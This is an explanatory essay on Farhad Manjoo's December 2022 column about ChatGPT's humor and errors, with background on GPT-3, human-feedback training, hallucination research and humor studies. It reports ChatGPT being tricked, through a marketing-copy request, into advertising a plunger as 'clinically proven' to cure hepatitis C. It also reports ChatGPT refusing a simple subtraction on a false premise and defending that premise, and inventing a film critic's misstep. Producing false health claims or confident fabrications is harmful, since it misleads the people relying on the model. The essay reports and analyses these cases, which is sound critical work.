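# Farhad Manjoo's first reactions to ChatGPT in late 2022

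## Manjoo's view of machine writing before ChatGPT

The New York Times printed Farhad Manjoo's opinion column *ChatGPT Has a Devastating Sense of Humor* on December 17, 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot. Manjoo found ChatGPT funny and called modesty its best feature, but also showed several of its errors. They declined to praise or condemn it strongly because they thought its potential for harm and for good was quite limited, at least for the moment.

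Manjoo, who uses the pronoun "they", wrote a technology column for Slate from 2008 to 2013, spent a few months at the Wall Street Journal, and took over the New York Times's technology column in early 2014. The Times moved them to its opinion pages at the end of 2018, where they stayed until 2023. *NY Times tech columnist Manjoo moves to opinion section* (Roush, 2018) reprinted the editors' announcement, which promised a column on how new devices, networks and "forms of intelligence" were changing society and often undermining it.

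Manjoo's 2008 book about truth and media, *True Enough: Learning to Live in a Post-Fact Society*, bears on what they later wrote about machines. In a radio interview about the book, WNYC Studios' *The Convenient Untruths*, Manjoo described an experiment from the late 1960s in which students listened to speeches through static and could press a button to clear it for a moment. Nonsmokers cleared the static during speeches on the harm of smoking, while smokers cleared it during speeches that told them smoking was not so bad. Psychologists call this selective exposure, and Manjoo thought that blogs, talk radio and cable news had made it much easier. Manjoo also argued that once any photograph might be a forgery, people have a license to dismiss the real ones.

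In September 2011, Manjoo discussed machines that write in *Will Robots Steal Your Job?* (2011), a Slate series on the automation of skilled jobs. Afflictor's *They’re Poised To Replace Humans Across A Wide Range Of Industries* preserves part of the introduction, in which Manjoo predicted that within a decade machines would be diagnosing diseases, handling lawsuits and "even writing stories just like this one." For one installment, a colleague, Chris Wilson, built "Robottke", a program meant to pick the links that the blogger Jason Kottke might pick. It gathered pages from sources Kottke was likely to read and ranked them by how many of his favorite topics each mentioned. Manjoo judged the result far from perfect but not bad. Kottke pointed out that his readers cared less about the links than about what he wrote to go with them, and the program did poorly at that part.

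A few weeks later, in the radio commentary *The robots are coming! The robots are coming!*, Manjoo (2011) described a "nemesis", software from Automated Insights that turned a ball game's statistics into a news story by matching the numbers to a large stock of phrases. They called the prose rote but serviceable, expected it to improve, and said the software could put them out of work.

### The GPT-3 column of July 2020

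Nine years after the 2011 commentary, Manjoo opened the column "How Do You Know a Human Wrote This?" by saying they had never really worried that a computer might take their job. The earlier commentary directly contradicts this, but the line sets up a joke and probably shouldn't be taken literally. Manjoo said they often prayed for a machine rival, because they usually wrote by clawing at their own brain with a rusty pickaxe and hoping for a few flakes of wisdom. They then compared the flakes to dandruff and complained that a computer might have helped with the simile. The full column survives in a syndicated copy, Gulf News' *Artificial intelligence*.

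Manjoo was writing about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had just opened to a few hundred software developers. A language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to follow others. Older models often needed extra training for each use, such as training on flights for an airline's bot, but GPT-3 needed little. A user typed the beginning of a text, such as a resignation letter, and the model wrote the rest. Manjoo reported that one company was using it to turn bullet points into polite emails, and another to write dialogue for characters in text-adventure games.

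Manjoo's main example came from the writer Stew Fortier. He had given GPT-3 a single line announcing an interview in which Barack Obama explains why he has been banned for life from Golden Corral, a chain of all-you-can-eat buffets, and the model wrote the interview. In it, Obama admits to an "extensive shrimp-n-crab legs policy", under which he kept refilling his plate, despite an aching stomach, until he had emptied the buffet. Manjoo offered this as evidence that the software could be inventive and even funny. The example shows what GPT-3 could produce on a good try, but Manjoo didn't say how often it did worse. All the demonstrations in the column came from other people, which is one large difference from December 2022, when Manjoo talked to ChatGPT directly.

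Manjoo feared that machines would produce humanlike text in bulk, and asked how anyone would tell humans and machines apart. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, had already reported a relevant test. About 80 Americans read news articles of about 500 words and judged which ones a machine had written. They were right 88% of the time when the machine articles came from a deliberately bad model. With GPT-3's articles they were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so the problem Manjoo feared already existed for short news articles.

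Manjoo quoted the paper's list of possible misuses, which runs from misinformation and spam to fraudulent student essays, but left out the calmer assessment that follows it. Brown and colleagues had been watching forums where people discuss fraud and disinformation, and had found few experiments with language models and no successful deployments. They judged that these amateurs posed no immediate threat, though more reliable models could change that.

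In the column, Manjoo also worried about bias, which a model can pick up from the text it learns from, and about false statements. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, told Manjoo that she had given GPT-3 three sentences of her own about whales. She said she could tell that the text it added was original because it was "pretty much dead wrong."

Manjoo gave OpenAI credit for limiting access, vetting each application, requiring all text from the model to carry a disclosure that a bot wrote it, and inviting outside researchers to study the model's biases. These precautions "may be enough for now," Manjoo wrote. Manjoo ended the column by suggesting that a machine might soon replace them as a columnist, and that readers might even miss them. The Dangerous Economist's *Will computer programs replace newspaper columnists?* (2020), a blog post from July 31, used the column to illustrate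 structural unemployment, which arises when workers' skills no longer match the available jobs.

### How a word predictor became a chatbot

GPT-3 was awkward to talk to because of how it was trained. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole collection. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia. To write, the model runs the same calculation on the user's prompt, picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

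This procedure does not favor helpful replies. On the web, a question may be followed by another question, and a good predictor will reproduce that. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, therefore called the prediction objective "misaligned", because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Alignment here means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. In the December 2022 column, Manjoo described it as carrying out the goals of the system's creators, "in other words, to resist causing harm." But carrying out those goals can cause harm, since creators may have harmful or careless goals. The worry behind the term predates rude chatbots and extends beyond them. Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy,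 told Lopez (2022), in *A Smarter Robot*, a Times newsletter from the same month, that developers might accidentally train AI systems to pursue goals that conflict with people's own.

OpenAI's remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more highly rated ones. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

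1. For some 13,000 prompts, the researchers collected examples of good answers that people had written, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The model then produced several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict which answer a contractor would prefer, and to express this as a score.
3. The first model answered prompts from a further set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm shifted the first model toward answers with higher scores.

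The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to the full GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with human values in general.

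Manjoo correctly told readers that OpenAI had hired people to talk to the machine and rate its responses, but omitted the reward model. People rate only a sample of answers. For the rest, training relies on the reward model's predictions of what those people would like, which amplifies any quirks in their taste.

### Why the models make things up

Shane's whales are an example of hallucination, a false statement that a model makes up and presents as fact. Manjoo explained in 2022 that AI systems do this "when AI systems get confused." Later theory needs no confusion. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from an easier task than writing, that of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the test statements are valid, and the other half are plausible errors drawn at random. Any language model can do the sorting, if one counts a statement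 as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They then prove that

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

Here err is the share of errors in what the model writes, and err_sort is how often it sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| count the valid statements and the plausible errors, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, which is small after training on text. For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is tiny. No pattern lets a model work out a date it has not seen, so it sorts badly and must write falsehoods at roughly twice its sorting error rate or more. By a related bound, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from that training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even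 if the text contains no errors.

The second stage of training could teach a model to avoid this by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance.

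Manjoo's column presented human ratings as OpenAI's answer to hallucination as well as misalignment, but whether ratings reduce hallucination is less clear than the column suggests. There is good evidence that they did help. On tasks where the answer should contain only what was in the prompt, such as summaries, Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, that the reward model learns this preference, and that a fluent fabrication can then score higher than an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters favor answers that agree with them. It also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. If so, better training could use those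 signals to reduce hallucination below the 2022 rate.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI put ChatGPT online on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, built on a newer model from the GPT-3.5 series. The company trained it in the same way but made it conversational by adding whole dialogues in which human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. To show the difference, OpenAI gave both programs a trick request to tell about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT's answer was that he came and was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT's answer began with the fact that he died in 1506 and then described an imaginary visit.

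The first version of ChatGPT had no internet connection, so everything it produced about the world came from its training. Manjoo put its knowledge cutoff in late 2021. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the Times whose December piece ran in the NZ Herald, put the cutoff before 2021 and found that some answers felt stale.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it published a list of the model's faults. The first was that it "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers." OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. The reinforcement stage had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. And training it to imitate human answers could mislead it, because the ideal answer depends on the information the model has, while the example reflects what the human trainer knows.

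The other faults were smaller, but users would soon notice them. The model could claim not to know an answer, then give the correct one when the question was slightly reworded. It usually guessed what ambiguous questions meant when it should have asked. It was wordy and kept repeating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. The company attributed this partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough. The model also sometimes complied with harmful requests or showed bias, and OpenAI expected its filter for unsafe content to miss some cases and block some harmless ones. The company asked users to report problems and offered a prize of up to $500 in credits for its software.

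## What Manjoo tried in December 2022, and the verdict on its writing and humor

Manjoo began by asking ChatGPT simple trivia questions and soon moved on to the Federal Reserve, the nature of consciousness, words such as "woke" and "Karen", ethical dilemmas in parenting, and how to support colleagues on strike. Only a few of the exchanges were published, and the first is about whether a hot dog is a sandwich.

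ChatGPT answered that people disagree and that the matter was up to Manjoo. Manjoo said a hot dog is a sandwich and asked why some people think otherwise. ChatGPT replied that a hot dog comes in a bun, not between slices of bread, and that some people find a sausage too unlike the usual fillings. Manjoo objected that a sandwich might not need two pieces of bread. ChatGPT then conceded that no strict definition exists, offered one definition with bread on both sides of the filling and another with bread only underneath, and concluded that it depends on whom you ask. Manjoo compared this to a Supreme Court nominee at a confirmation hearing.

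ChatGPT answered more serious questions in the same way. Asked whether a war can be just, it essentially said that opinions differ, at least in the part Manjoo quoted. Its answer on whether abortion is murder was fuller. It set the belief that a fetus is a living being with full rights against the belief that a fetus cannot yet live independently, and concluded that there may be no single correct answer. On the Electoral College, it weighed the complaint that votes count unequally against the defense that the system gives every state a voice and stops candidates from courting only the big population centers. Manjoo found these answers "wishy-washy" and caught a wording error in the Electoral College answer.

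ChatGPT answered science questions more firmly. It wrote that climate change is happening now, that a vast amount of evidence supports evolution, and that the Earth is not flat. How firmly it answered seems to have depended on whether experts agree. Human ratings may explain this, since a rater would probably mark down a firm position on abortion and a hesitant answer about the shape of the Earth, but Manjoo didn't discuss the cause.

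### Vaccines, a poem and a plunger

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told Manjoo that the model could challenge incorrect premises and reject inappropriate requests. To show this, Manjoo played devil's advocate and asked whether vaccines cause autism. ChatGPT flatly said no, but in a clumsy sentence that described a debunked theory as "thoroughly debunked" by research. Manjoo then wrote that their uncle said vaccines do cause autism. ChatGPT tactfully acknowledged that a trusted person's worries carry weight, but warned that not everything people hear is true, repeated that no evidence supports the link, and suggested talking to a healthcare provider. This was only light pressure, though, and Manjoo did not print a longer argument.

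Manjoo next tried to get around the chatbot's guardrails, the training and rules meant to stop it from giving harmful or false answers, by asking for a poem about vaccines causing autism. ChatGPT began with "Sure", but the poem's first line attributed the claim to other people ("they say"), the second called it a myth, and two further verses praised vaccines. Manjoo had tried many such tricks and was surprised by how often they failed.

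One trick that worked was to ask for marketing copy, which Manjoo described as known for stretching the truth. They asked ChatGPT to advertise a new toilet plunger that came in several colors, cleared any clog in one plunge, made long-distance phone calls and cured hepatitis C. "Hilariously, it obliged," Manjoo wrote. The advertisement assured customers that the plunger was "clinically proven" to cure the disease, and that they could make a call by putting an ear to the handle. Manjoo presented it as a case of false health information slipping past the guardrails.

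### Does the column support its headline?

In the column's second sentence, Manjoo credited ChatGPT with a "devastating" sense of humor, "dead-on mimicry" and an ability to rhyme "like nobody's business". Manjoo then praised its "overwhelming reasonableness". A machine passes the Turing test if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. Manjoo joked that when ChatGPT fails, it is usually because it declines to give an opinion, which real people on the internet rarely do. Manjoo had talked to many computers, and ChatGPT was the first they found fun and interesting.

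Nearly every printed exchange shows ChatGPT being reasonable, though the value of its hedging is a separate question. The evidence that it could rhyme is poor. The lines in the one verse Manjoo quoted end in "autism", "fallacy", "science" and "coincidence", and only the last two come close to rhyming. The plunger advertisement imitates its genre well, down to the salesman's "But that's not all", but the column has no imitation of a particular writer. Other people were trying that in the same weeks. MetaFilter's *Does ChatGPT have a sense of humor?* (2022), a forum thread from December 23, discussed a humor writer who had ChatGPT redo his work in the styles of George Saunders, David Sedaris and the sitcom character George Costanza. The person who posted it wondered whether the AI had got the joke or was the punchline.

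The plunger is almost the only example by which to judge ChatGPT's humor. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) sets out a common theory of jokes, in which something breaks an expectation and a new interpretation then makes sense of the break. Manjoo's request supplied the break and already had the shape of a joke, since it listed two dull features and then two impossible ones. ChatGPT's reply made some sense of them, because sales patter treats every property of a product as a benefit, and a plunger with a handle does look a little like something one could hold to the ear. ChatGPT added the ear and the clinical proof, and both are good additions. Stew Fortier's Obama interview, which Manjoo had admired in 2020, worked in much the same way. A person thought of the ban from the buffet, and GPT-3 added the deadpan details of the shrimp and crab legs.

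The column shows that ChatGPT could play along well with somebody else's absurd idea, but it has no example of ChatGPT coming up with one. Manjoo may well have seen better jokes in two weeks of conversation than the column had room for, but readers had to take the word "devastating" largely on trust.

### Two tests from 2023

Researchers soon tested the same generation of ChatGPT more carefully. OpenAI has long since replaced those models, but the results are the closest available check on what Manjoo wrote.

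Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, ran three experiments between January and March 2023. In the first, they asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, using ten differently worded requests and a fresh conversation each time. Of the 1,008 jokes they received, more than 90% were the same 25. The most common, about a scarecrow that wins an award for being "outstanding in his field", came up 140 times, and the top four made up about half of all the jokes. All 25 were old jokes that an internet search would find. About half of the remaining 99 were variations on the same jokes, and some of these no longer made sense. In one, a man puts his money in a blender because he wants to make time fly, but the pun works only if he blends a watch.

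In the second experiment, ChatGPT had to explain the 25 jokes, and 23 of its explanations were sound. It correctly explained that "two-tired", in a joke about a bicycle, sounds like "too tired". But it hallucinated again when explaining one of the stray jokes, which had no point. In that joke, a cookie went to the gym to get "a-cookie-dized", and ChatGPT said this was a pun on "categorized". A person would more likely have said they didn't get it.

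For the third experiment, Jentzsch and Kersting rewrote the jokes by hand. They removed the wordplay from some, turned others from a question and answer into a plain sentence, and removed two features at once from others. They then asked ChatGPT what kind of sentence each one was. It labeled all 25 originals as jokes and none of the versions with two features missing. It also labeled as jokes nearly half of the versions missing only the wordplay, though nothing funny was left in them. When only the question format was missing, it failed to label slightly more than half as jokes, even though the pun was intact. Jentzsch and Kersting took some encouragement from the fact that a single joke-like feature was never enough for the model to call a sentence a joke. The two mixed results are less encouraging, since they suggest that the format counted about as much as the pun. However, the question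 was loose enough that a model might well detect a pun and still describe the sentence by its grammar.

In *How funny is ChatGPT?*, Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) collected new jokes and had the public rate them. In October 2023 they gave nine prompts to people recruited online, and kept the answers of 105 after excluding 18 who admitted copying. Some prompts asked for a funny phrase to fit an acronym such as "C.O.W.", some asked people to fill in a blank, such as the name of a lesser-known room in the White House, and some asked for a cutting remark, such as one about a friend's terrible singing. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote 20 answers to each prompt. Another 200 people then rated a random selection of the answers from 0 to 6 without knowing who or what had written them.

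Raters gave ChatGPT's answers an average funniness score of 2.63 and the human answers 2.20. Both were below the scale's midpoint of 3, so neither side was very funny. About 70% of the raters gave ChatGPT the higher average. It outscored 63% of the human writers at filling in blanks, 73% at acronyms and 87% at cutting remarks. The last result is odd because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid offense. The human writers were amateurs who earned $2.58 for the whole job.

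Gorenz and Schwarz therefore ran a second study comparing ChatGPT with professionals. They showed it the 50 most recent headlines from the "Local" section of The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and asked for 20 more in the same style. They chose local news because it dates slowly and ChatGPT's training data didn't cover recent events. Then 217 students rated five headlines from ChatGPT and five from The Onion, again without knowing which were which. The Onion averaged 2.49 and ChatGPT 2.37, a difference that could be due to chance. The highest-rated headline was ChatGPT's, about a local man who discovers a new emotion and still can't describe it properly. A search found no sign that ChatGPT had copied its headlines.

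Gorenz and Schwarz described the two sets as comparable in quality. That is fair, although "close to The Onion" would be safer than "equal to it", because the study could reliably detect only gaps of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more, and 49% of the students preferred The Onion's headlines on average, while 37% preferred ChatGPT's. ChatGPT also had 50 professional examples to work from. But The Onion's headlines had already been through an editor, while nobody had picked out the best of ChatGPT's.

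### How the same chatbot could be stale and funny

The two studies differ mainly in what the researchers asked for. When simply asked for a joke, a model that favors likely words will keep giving one of those that appear most often in its training text. A prompt about a lesser-known room in the White House has no such stock answer. Gorenz and Schwarz made this point too, and warned that vague prompts without examples or constraints may produce worse jokes.

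Training on human ratings probably made the repetition worse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which raters tended to favor answers to which the model had already assigned high probability before that training, even when other answers were equally correct. A reward model that learns these ratings perfectly will also learn the preference for typical answers, which makes the chatbot's responses less varied.

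The studies also measured different things. Jentzsch and Kersting counted how many different jokes the model produced, while Gorenz and Schwarz measured how funny a single answer was to someone who saw it once. The scarecrow joke is tiresome the hundredth time, but each conversation was new, so the model had no record of having used it before. People who meet a lot of strangers also reuse their jokes. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the two studies, which could explain some of the gap.

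Users noticed that the type of request affected the jokes. In the comments on *ChatGPT has a sense of humor (sort of)*, a June 2023 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, one reader compared the ten most frequent jokes, which the post quoted, to those in Christmas crackers. Another had asked for jokes that led to a particular punchline and got "some not bad replies", though none he thought were of professional quality. Manjoo's plunger request was also specific. If they had just asked for a joke, they would quite likely have got the one about the scarecrow, and the column might have had a different headline.

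### Humor in newer models

The broadest recent test is a contest called MWAHAHA, which Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) describe in *SemEval-2026 Task 1*. Thirty-seven teams entered programs that wrote short jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese or captions for animated images. To make memorized jokes useless, the organizers required each joke to use an unusual pair of words or to refer to a recent headline. MWAHAHA let anyone on the internet vote on which of two outputs was funnier, and paid further judges to do the same. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turned the votes into ratings. It gives each program a strength $s$ such that

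$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B},$$

and finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

The organizers also entered Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, with simple prompts. It tied for first place in every part of the contest. Many teams had built systems that wrote many jokes and ranked them, or that followed theories of humor, but most of these beat the plain model only by amounts within the margin of error. By then, an ordinary chatbot model with a specific request was about as good as anything specialists built around one. The contest compared programs only with each other, so it doesn't show how they would do against people.

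Studies that did include people have had mixed results, partly depending on which people they included. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Oogiri, a Japanese form of improvised comedy, and placed them between weak and middling human players. Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows* reported a 2025 study in which memes by OpenAI's GPT-4o were funnier on average than people's, although people made the very best ones. Lemmens and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)*, edited by Miller, Amir and colleagues (2026), mixed GPT-4o's insults with snippets from televised celebrity roasts, and blind readers rated the two about the same. That is a strong result against professionals, but the readers judged the roasts without the comedians' delivery.

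The models were weaker at judging what is funny. In another of the workshop papers, Fettach and colleagues had five leading models play Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players choose the funniest of several cards. Over 9,894 rounds, the models did better than chance but agreed only modestly with human players, and they agreed with each other considerably more. Sakabe and colleagues also found that models gave most weight to novelty when judging answers, while people gave most weight to empathy.

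Training models to judge humor can narrow this gap. The Daily Cartoonist's *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?* (2026) reported in December on researchers in Turkey who worked with Bob Mankoff, a former cartoon editor of The New Yorker. They trained models to pick the funnier of competing captions and explain the choice. Their best model predicted readers' preferences 76.1% of the time, compared with 65.6% for non-experts.

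## The errors Manjoo found and the warnings they gave

ChatGPT's worst failure in the column was on a subtraction problem. Manjoo asked how much water the largest Great Lake would have to lose to match the volume of the smallest. ChatGPT replied that this was not possible. It named Lake Superior as the largest, with 2,902 cubic miles of water, and Lake Ontario as the smallest, with 393. Subtracting the second figure from the first would have given an answer of 2,509 cubic miles.

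ChatGPT's choice of Lake Ontario as the smallest Great Lake was also doubtful. Ontario has the smallest surface area of the five, but Lake Erie holds the least water. *Physical Features of the Great Lakes*, a US Environmental Protection Agency table that now lists Lake Ontario as "Lake America", gives Ontario an area of 7,340 square miles and an average depth of 283 feet, and Erie 9,910 square miles and 62 feet. Multiplying area by average depth gives about 393 cubic miles for Ontario and 116 for Erie. With Erie as the smallest lake, the answer becomes 2,902 − 116 = 2,786 cubic miles. Someone who ranks lakes by area could defend ChatGPT's choice, and Manjoo did not challenge it because a bigger error followed.

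ChatGPT refused to do the subtraction because, it said, Lake Superior was "already at its minimum volume" and could not be drained any further. Manjoo asked what would happen if someone pumped all the water out. ChatGPT replied that a lake's minimum volume is the smallest amount of water it can hold, given its size, shape and depth, and that a pump would always leave some behind. In fact, the shape of a basin sets only the maximum amount of water it can hold.

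The two answers also contradict each other. In the first, ChatGPT said Lake Superior could not lose any of its 2,902 cubic miles, but in the second it said pumping would leave "a small but non-zero amount". Manjoo's original request would have left 393 cubic miles in the lake, which is more than a small amount, so ChatGPT should have done the subtraction even if lakes did have minimum volumes. The idea of a minimum volume may have come from real phrases in its training text, though this is only a guess. For example, water drains by gravity only down to the level of the outlet, and EPA's volumes carry the note "measured at low water".

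The error in the Electoral College answer was much smaller. ChatGPT wrote that a candidate who "wins a small number of votes" in a large state may get more electoral votes than one who wins many votes in a small state. Nearly every state gives all its electors to the statewide winner, so a candidate with few votes in a large state would normally get none. Manjoo corrected this to a candidate who wins *by* a small number of votes, and changed "may" to "will". The corrected sentence makes sense, because a candidate who carries California by one vote gets 54 electors, while one who carries Wyoming by a landslide gets three. A human writer could easily drop the same word, and a reader who knew the system would put it back, but someone trying to learn the system would come away with a false idea of it.

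### Murati's explanation and Marcus's

Murati told Manjoo that OpenAI had released ChatGPT to the public partly to weed out such misunderstandings, and that the chatbot would improve as feedback came in. Manjoo added that it might also get smarter if OpenAI connected it to reliable data. Murati said human feedback had already produced a model that could "tell you when it's wrong" and ask follow-up questions. ChatGPT did neither in the lake conversation. It didn't ask which of two possible meanings of "smallest" Manjoo intended, and when Manjoo challenged the minimum volume, ChatGPT defended it at greater length. The column has no example of ChatGPT spotting its own factual mistake, although one bad conversation doesn't disprove Murati's claim about what the model can do.

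The other explanation came from Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology at New York University and a skeptic of deep learning, the technique behind ChatGPT. He granted that language models make for "nifty" demonstrations, but told Manjoo that ChatGPT was still unreliable, still hallucinated, and still didn't understand the physical or psychological world. Manjoo thought Marcus clearly had a point, and offered the lakes as proof. If Murati was right, errors of this kind should fade as feedback accumulates, but if Marcus was right, feedback might remove individual errors while others kept appearing from the same cause.

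Marcus made the case at greater length three weeks later in The Ezra Klein Show's *A Skeptical Take on the A.I. Revolution* (2023), a January 6 podcast episode hosted by another Times columnist. MindBlog's *A skeptical take on the AI revolution* (2023) reproduces parts of the transcript. Marcus called the system underneath ChatGPT the "king of pastiche". He said that, to a first approximation, it pastes together pieces of text and substitutes others that look similar. He thought this explained both its cool poems and its errors, because the system doesn't fully understand what connects the pieces. The lake answer fits this description well, because ChatGPT gave both volumes correctly to within a couple of cubic miles but did not subtract one from the other.

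Klein objected that people do much the same. He said he didn't really understand the Buddhist concept of emptiness and, if asked about it, would give an average of things he had read. Marcus replied that for many subjects people also build an internal model of something in the world and keep updating it, as he was doing with Klein while they talked. Klein's example shows that a person can talk fluently without such a model. However, Klein knew he lacked one and could warn his listener, while ChatGPT gave no such warning about the lake.

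Klein then brought up the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished lying, which involves knowing the truth and avoiding it, from bullshit, which is said without regard to the truth. Klein feared that ChatGPT would drive the cost of producing bullshit to zero without making accurate information any cheaper to produce. Marcus agreed, saying in a passage he later republished, "These systems have no conception of truth." He said they are sometimes right and sometimes wrong because they only generate probable text. He added that telling ChatGPT to say only true things would not make it do so.

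Nathan Labenz, a technology entrepreneur, attacked the episode the next day in a long Twitter thread that drew nearly 700,000 views. He said Marcus's claims had been accurate in 2020 or perhaps 2021 but were now two generations out of date. He argued that training on ratings gradually makes a model more truthful, because wrong answers are not useful and so get lower ratings. There is some support for this in evidence cited by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, in their 2025 theory of hallucination, that such training reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But an invented date would be much harder for a rater to catch than a popular myth, which is fairly easy to recognize.

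Kalai and colleagues also deny that predicting words means a model has no relation to truth. They argue that, statistically, producing text one word at a time matters no more for a model than for a human speaker. Since models also have internal signals of their own uncertainty, "no conception of truth" was probably too strong. A safer claim is that the models have some information about what is true but often don't use it.

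Marcus returned to the argument in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. He recalled that Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft board member, had offered in 2023 to bet any sum that hallucinations would fall to the rate of human experts within months. Marcus conceded that hallucinations might have declined but said they had not vanished. In his example, a user asked ChatGPT for a negative review of the film *Wicked* and got one, although ChatGPT had not seen the film. That part is a weak complaint, since the user had more or less asked for fiction. But ChatGPT then made up a career misstep by a real film critic. It admitted this only when the user asked for a link to the review in question, which didn't exist. ChatGPT could by then tell users when it was wrong, as Murati had described, at least if they knew to ask.

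### Was modesty its best feature?

Manjoo wrote that ChatGPT's "best feature is its modesty". Tired of reminders that its answers might be wrong, Manjoo asked, "If I have to double-check everything you say, what utility do you provide?" ChatGPT apologized and said that it was not a definitive source and that checking was ultimately the user's responsibility. Manjoo wrote that this humility made it a truly different kind of digital assistant, since few people online will admit they may be wrong.

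What a user needs is calibration, the match between how sure a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster. In the strictest version, on the days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other number. For answers to questions, the condition is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = t) = t$$

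for every level of confidence $t$.

Most of what Manjoo called modesty has little to do with calibration. When ChatGPT wrote that the definition of a sandwich varies from person to person, or that people disagree about just wars, there was no agreed answer to check its confidence against. The general disclaimers did concern facts, but they applied equally to every answer. Similarly, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A useful speaker also expresses more doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

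By this standard, the column's examples are poor evidence of modesty. ChatGPT was as firm in its wrong answer about Lake Superior as in its correct answers about evolution and the shape of the Earth. It expressed doubt only about the hot dog question. A reader with no prior knowledge could not have told from the tone which of the factual answers to check.

Training on human ratings may even have made calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results on multiple-choice questions for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Before reinforcement learning on human ratings, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers closely matched how often those answers were right, but afterward the match was worse. These results concern the internal probabilities of a later model, not the wording of ChatGPT's replies.

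Manjoo's reaction can still be defended. The disclaimers were true, and their advice was sound. Manjoo checked ChatGPT's answers, caught the errors and printed the worst one in full, so anyone who finished the column would have known that ChatGPT was not a reliable reference work. A chatbot that made the same mistakes without any warning would have been worse. Manjoo was also judging ChatGPT by a low standard, that of people on the internet.

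The disclaimers left all of the checking to the user, and ChatGPT never really answered Manjoo's question about what use it was. It could reasonably have said that it is useful wherever checking an answer takes less effort than producing one, as with jokes, which anyone can judge at a glance. It is less useful for facts, which often take as long to verify as to look up.

### The warnings about misuse

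Manjoo gave two warnings about misuse, both in one sentence. Something like ChatGPT might contribute to "confident-sounding viral misinformation" and might make it easier for students to cheat on essays. But they thought its potential was limited "at least for now", and compared it to a schmoozer at a cocktail party. They took comfort in Murati's assurance that OpenAI was monitoring how people used and misused the chatbot and quickly changing it to address evident harms.

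Monitoring helps more with some harms than others. A company can block requests for false health claims, though OpenAI had not blocked the plunger advertisement. A request for an essay on *Hamlet* is harder to block because a cheating student and a curious adult would ask for it in the same way. "For now" is also a weak reassurance about essays because students could already cheat with the free version, which wrote competent school prose. Even Marcus, who wrote in 2024 that many large companies were underwhelmed by ChatGPT, noted that high school students were still writing term papers with it.

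Marcus was far more alarmed about misinformation than Manjoo was. In the excerpts in MindBlog, he called such systems "a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society". He estimated that Russian trolls had spent about a million dollars a month during the 2016 US election, and said that they could now buy their own version of GPT-3 for less than $500,000 and produce unlimited text. OpenAI's monitoring would not cover a model that somebody else owned, so Manjoo's main reassurance does not apply here. Labenz, who disputed much of the interview, agreed that the problem was real.

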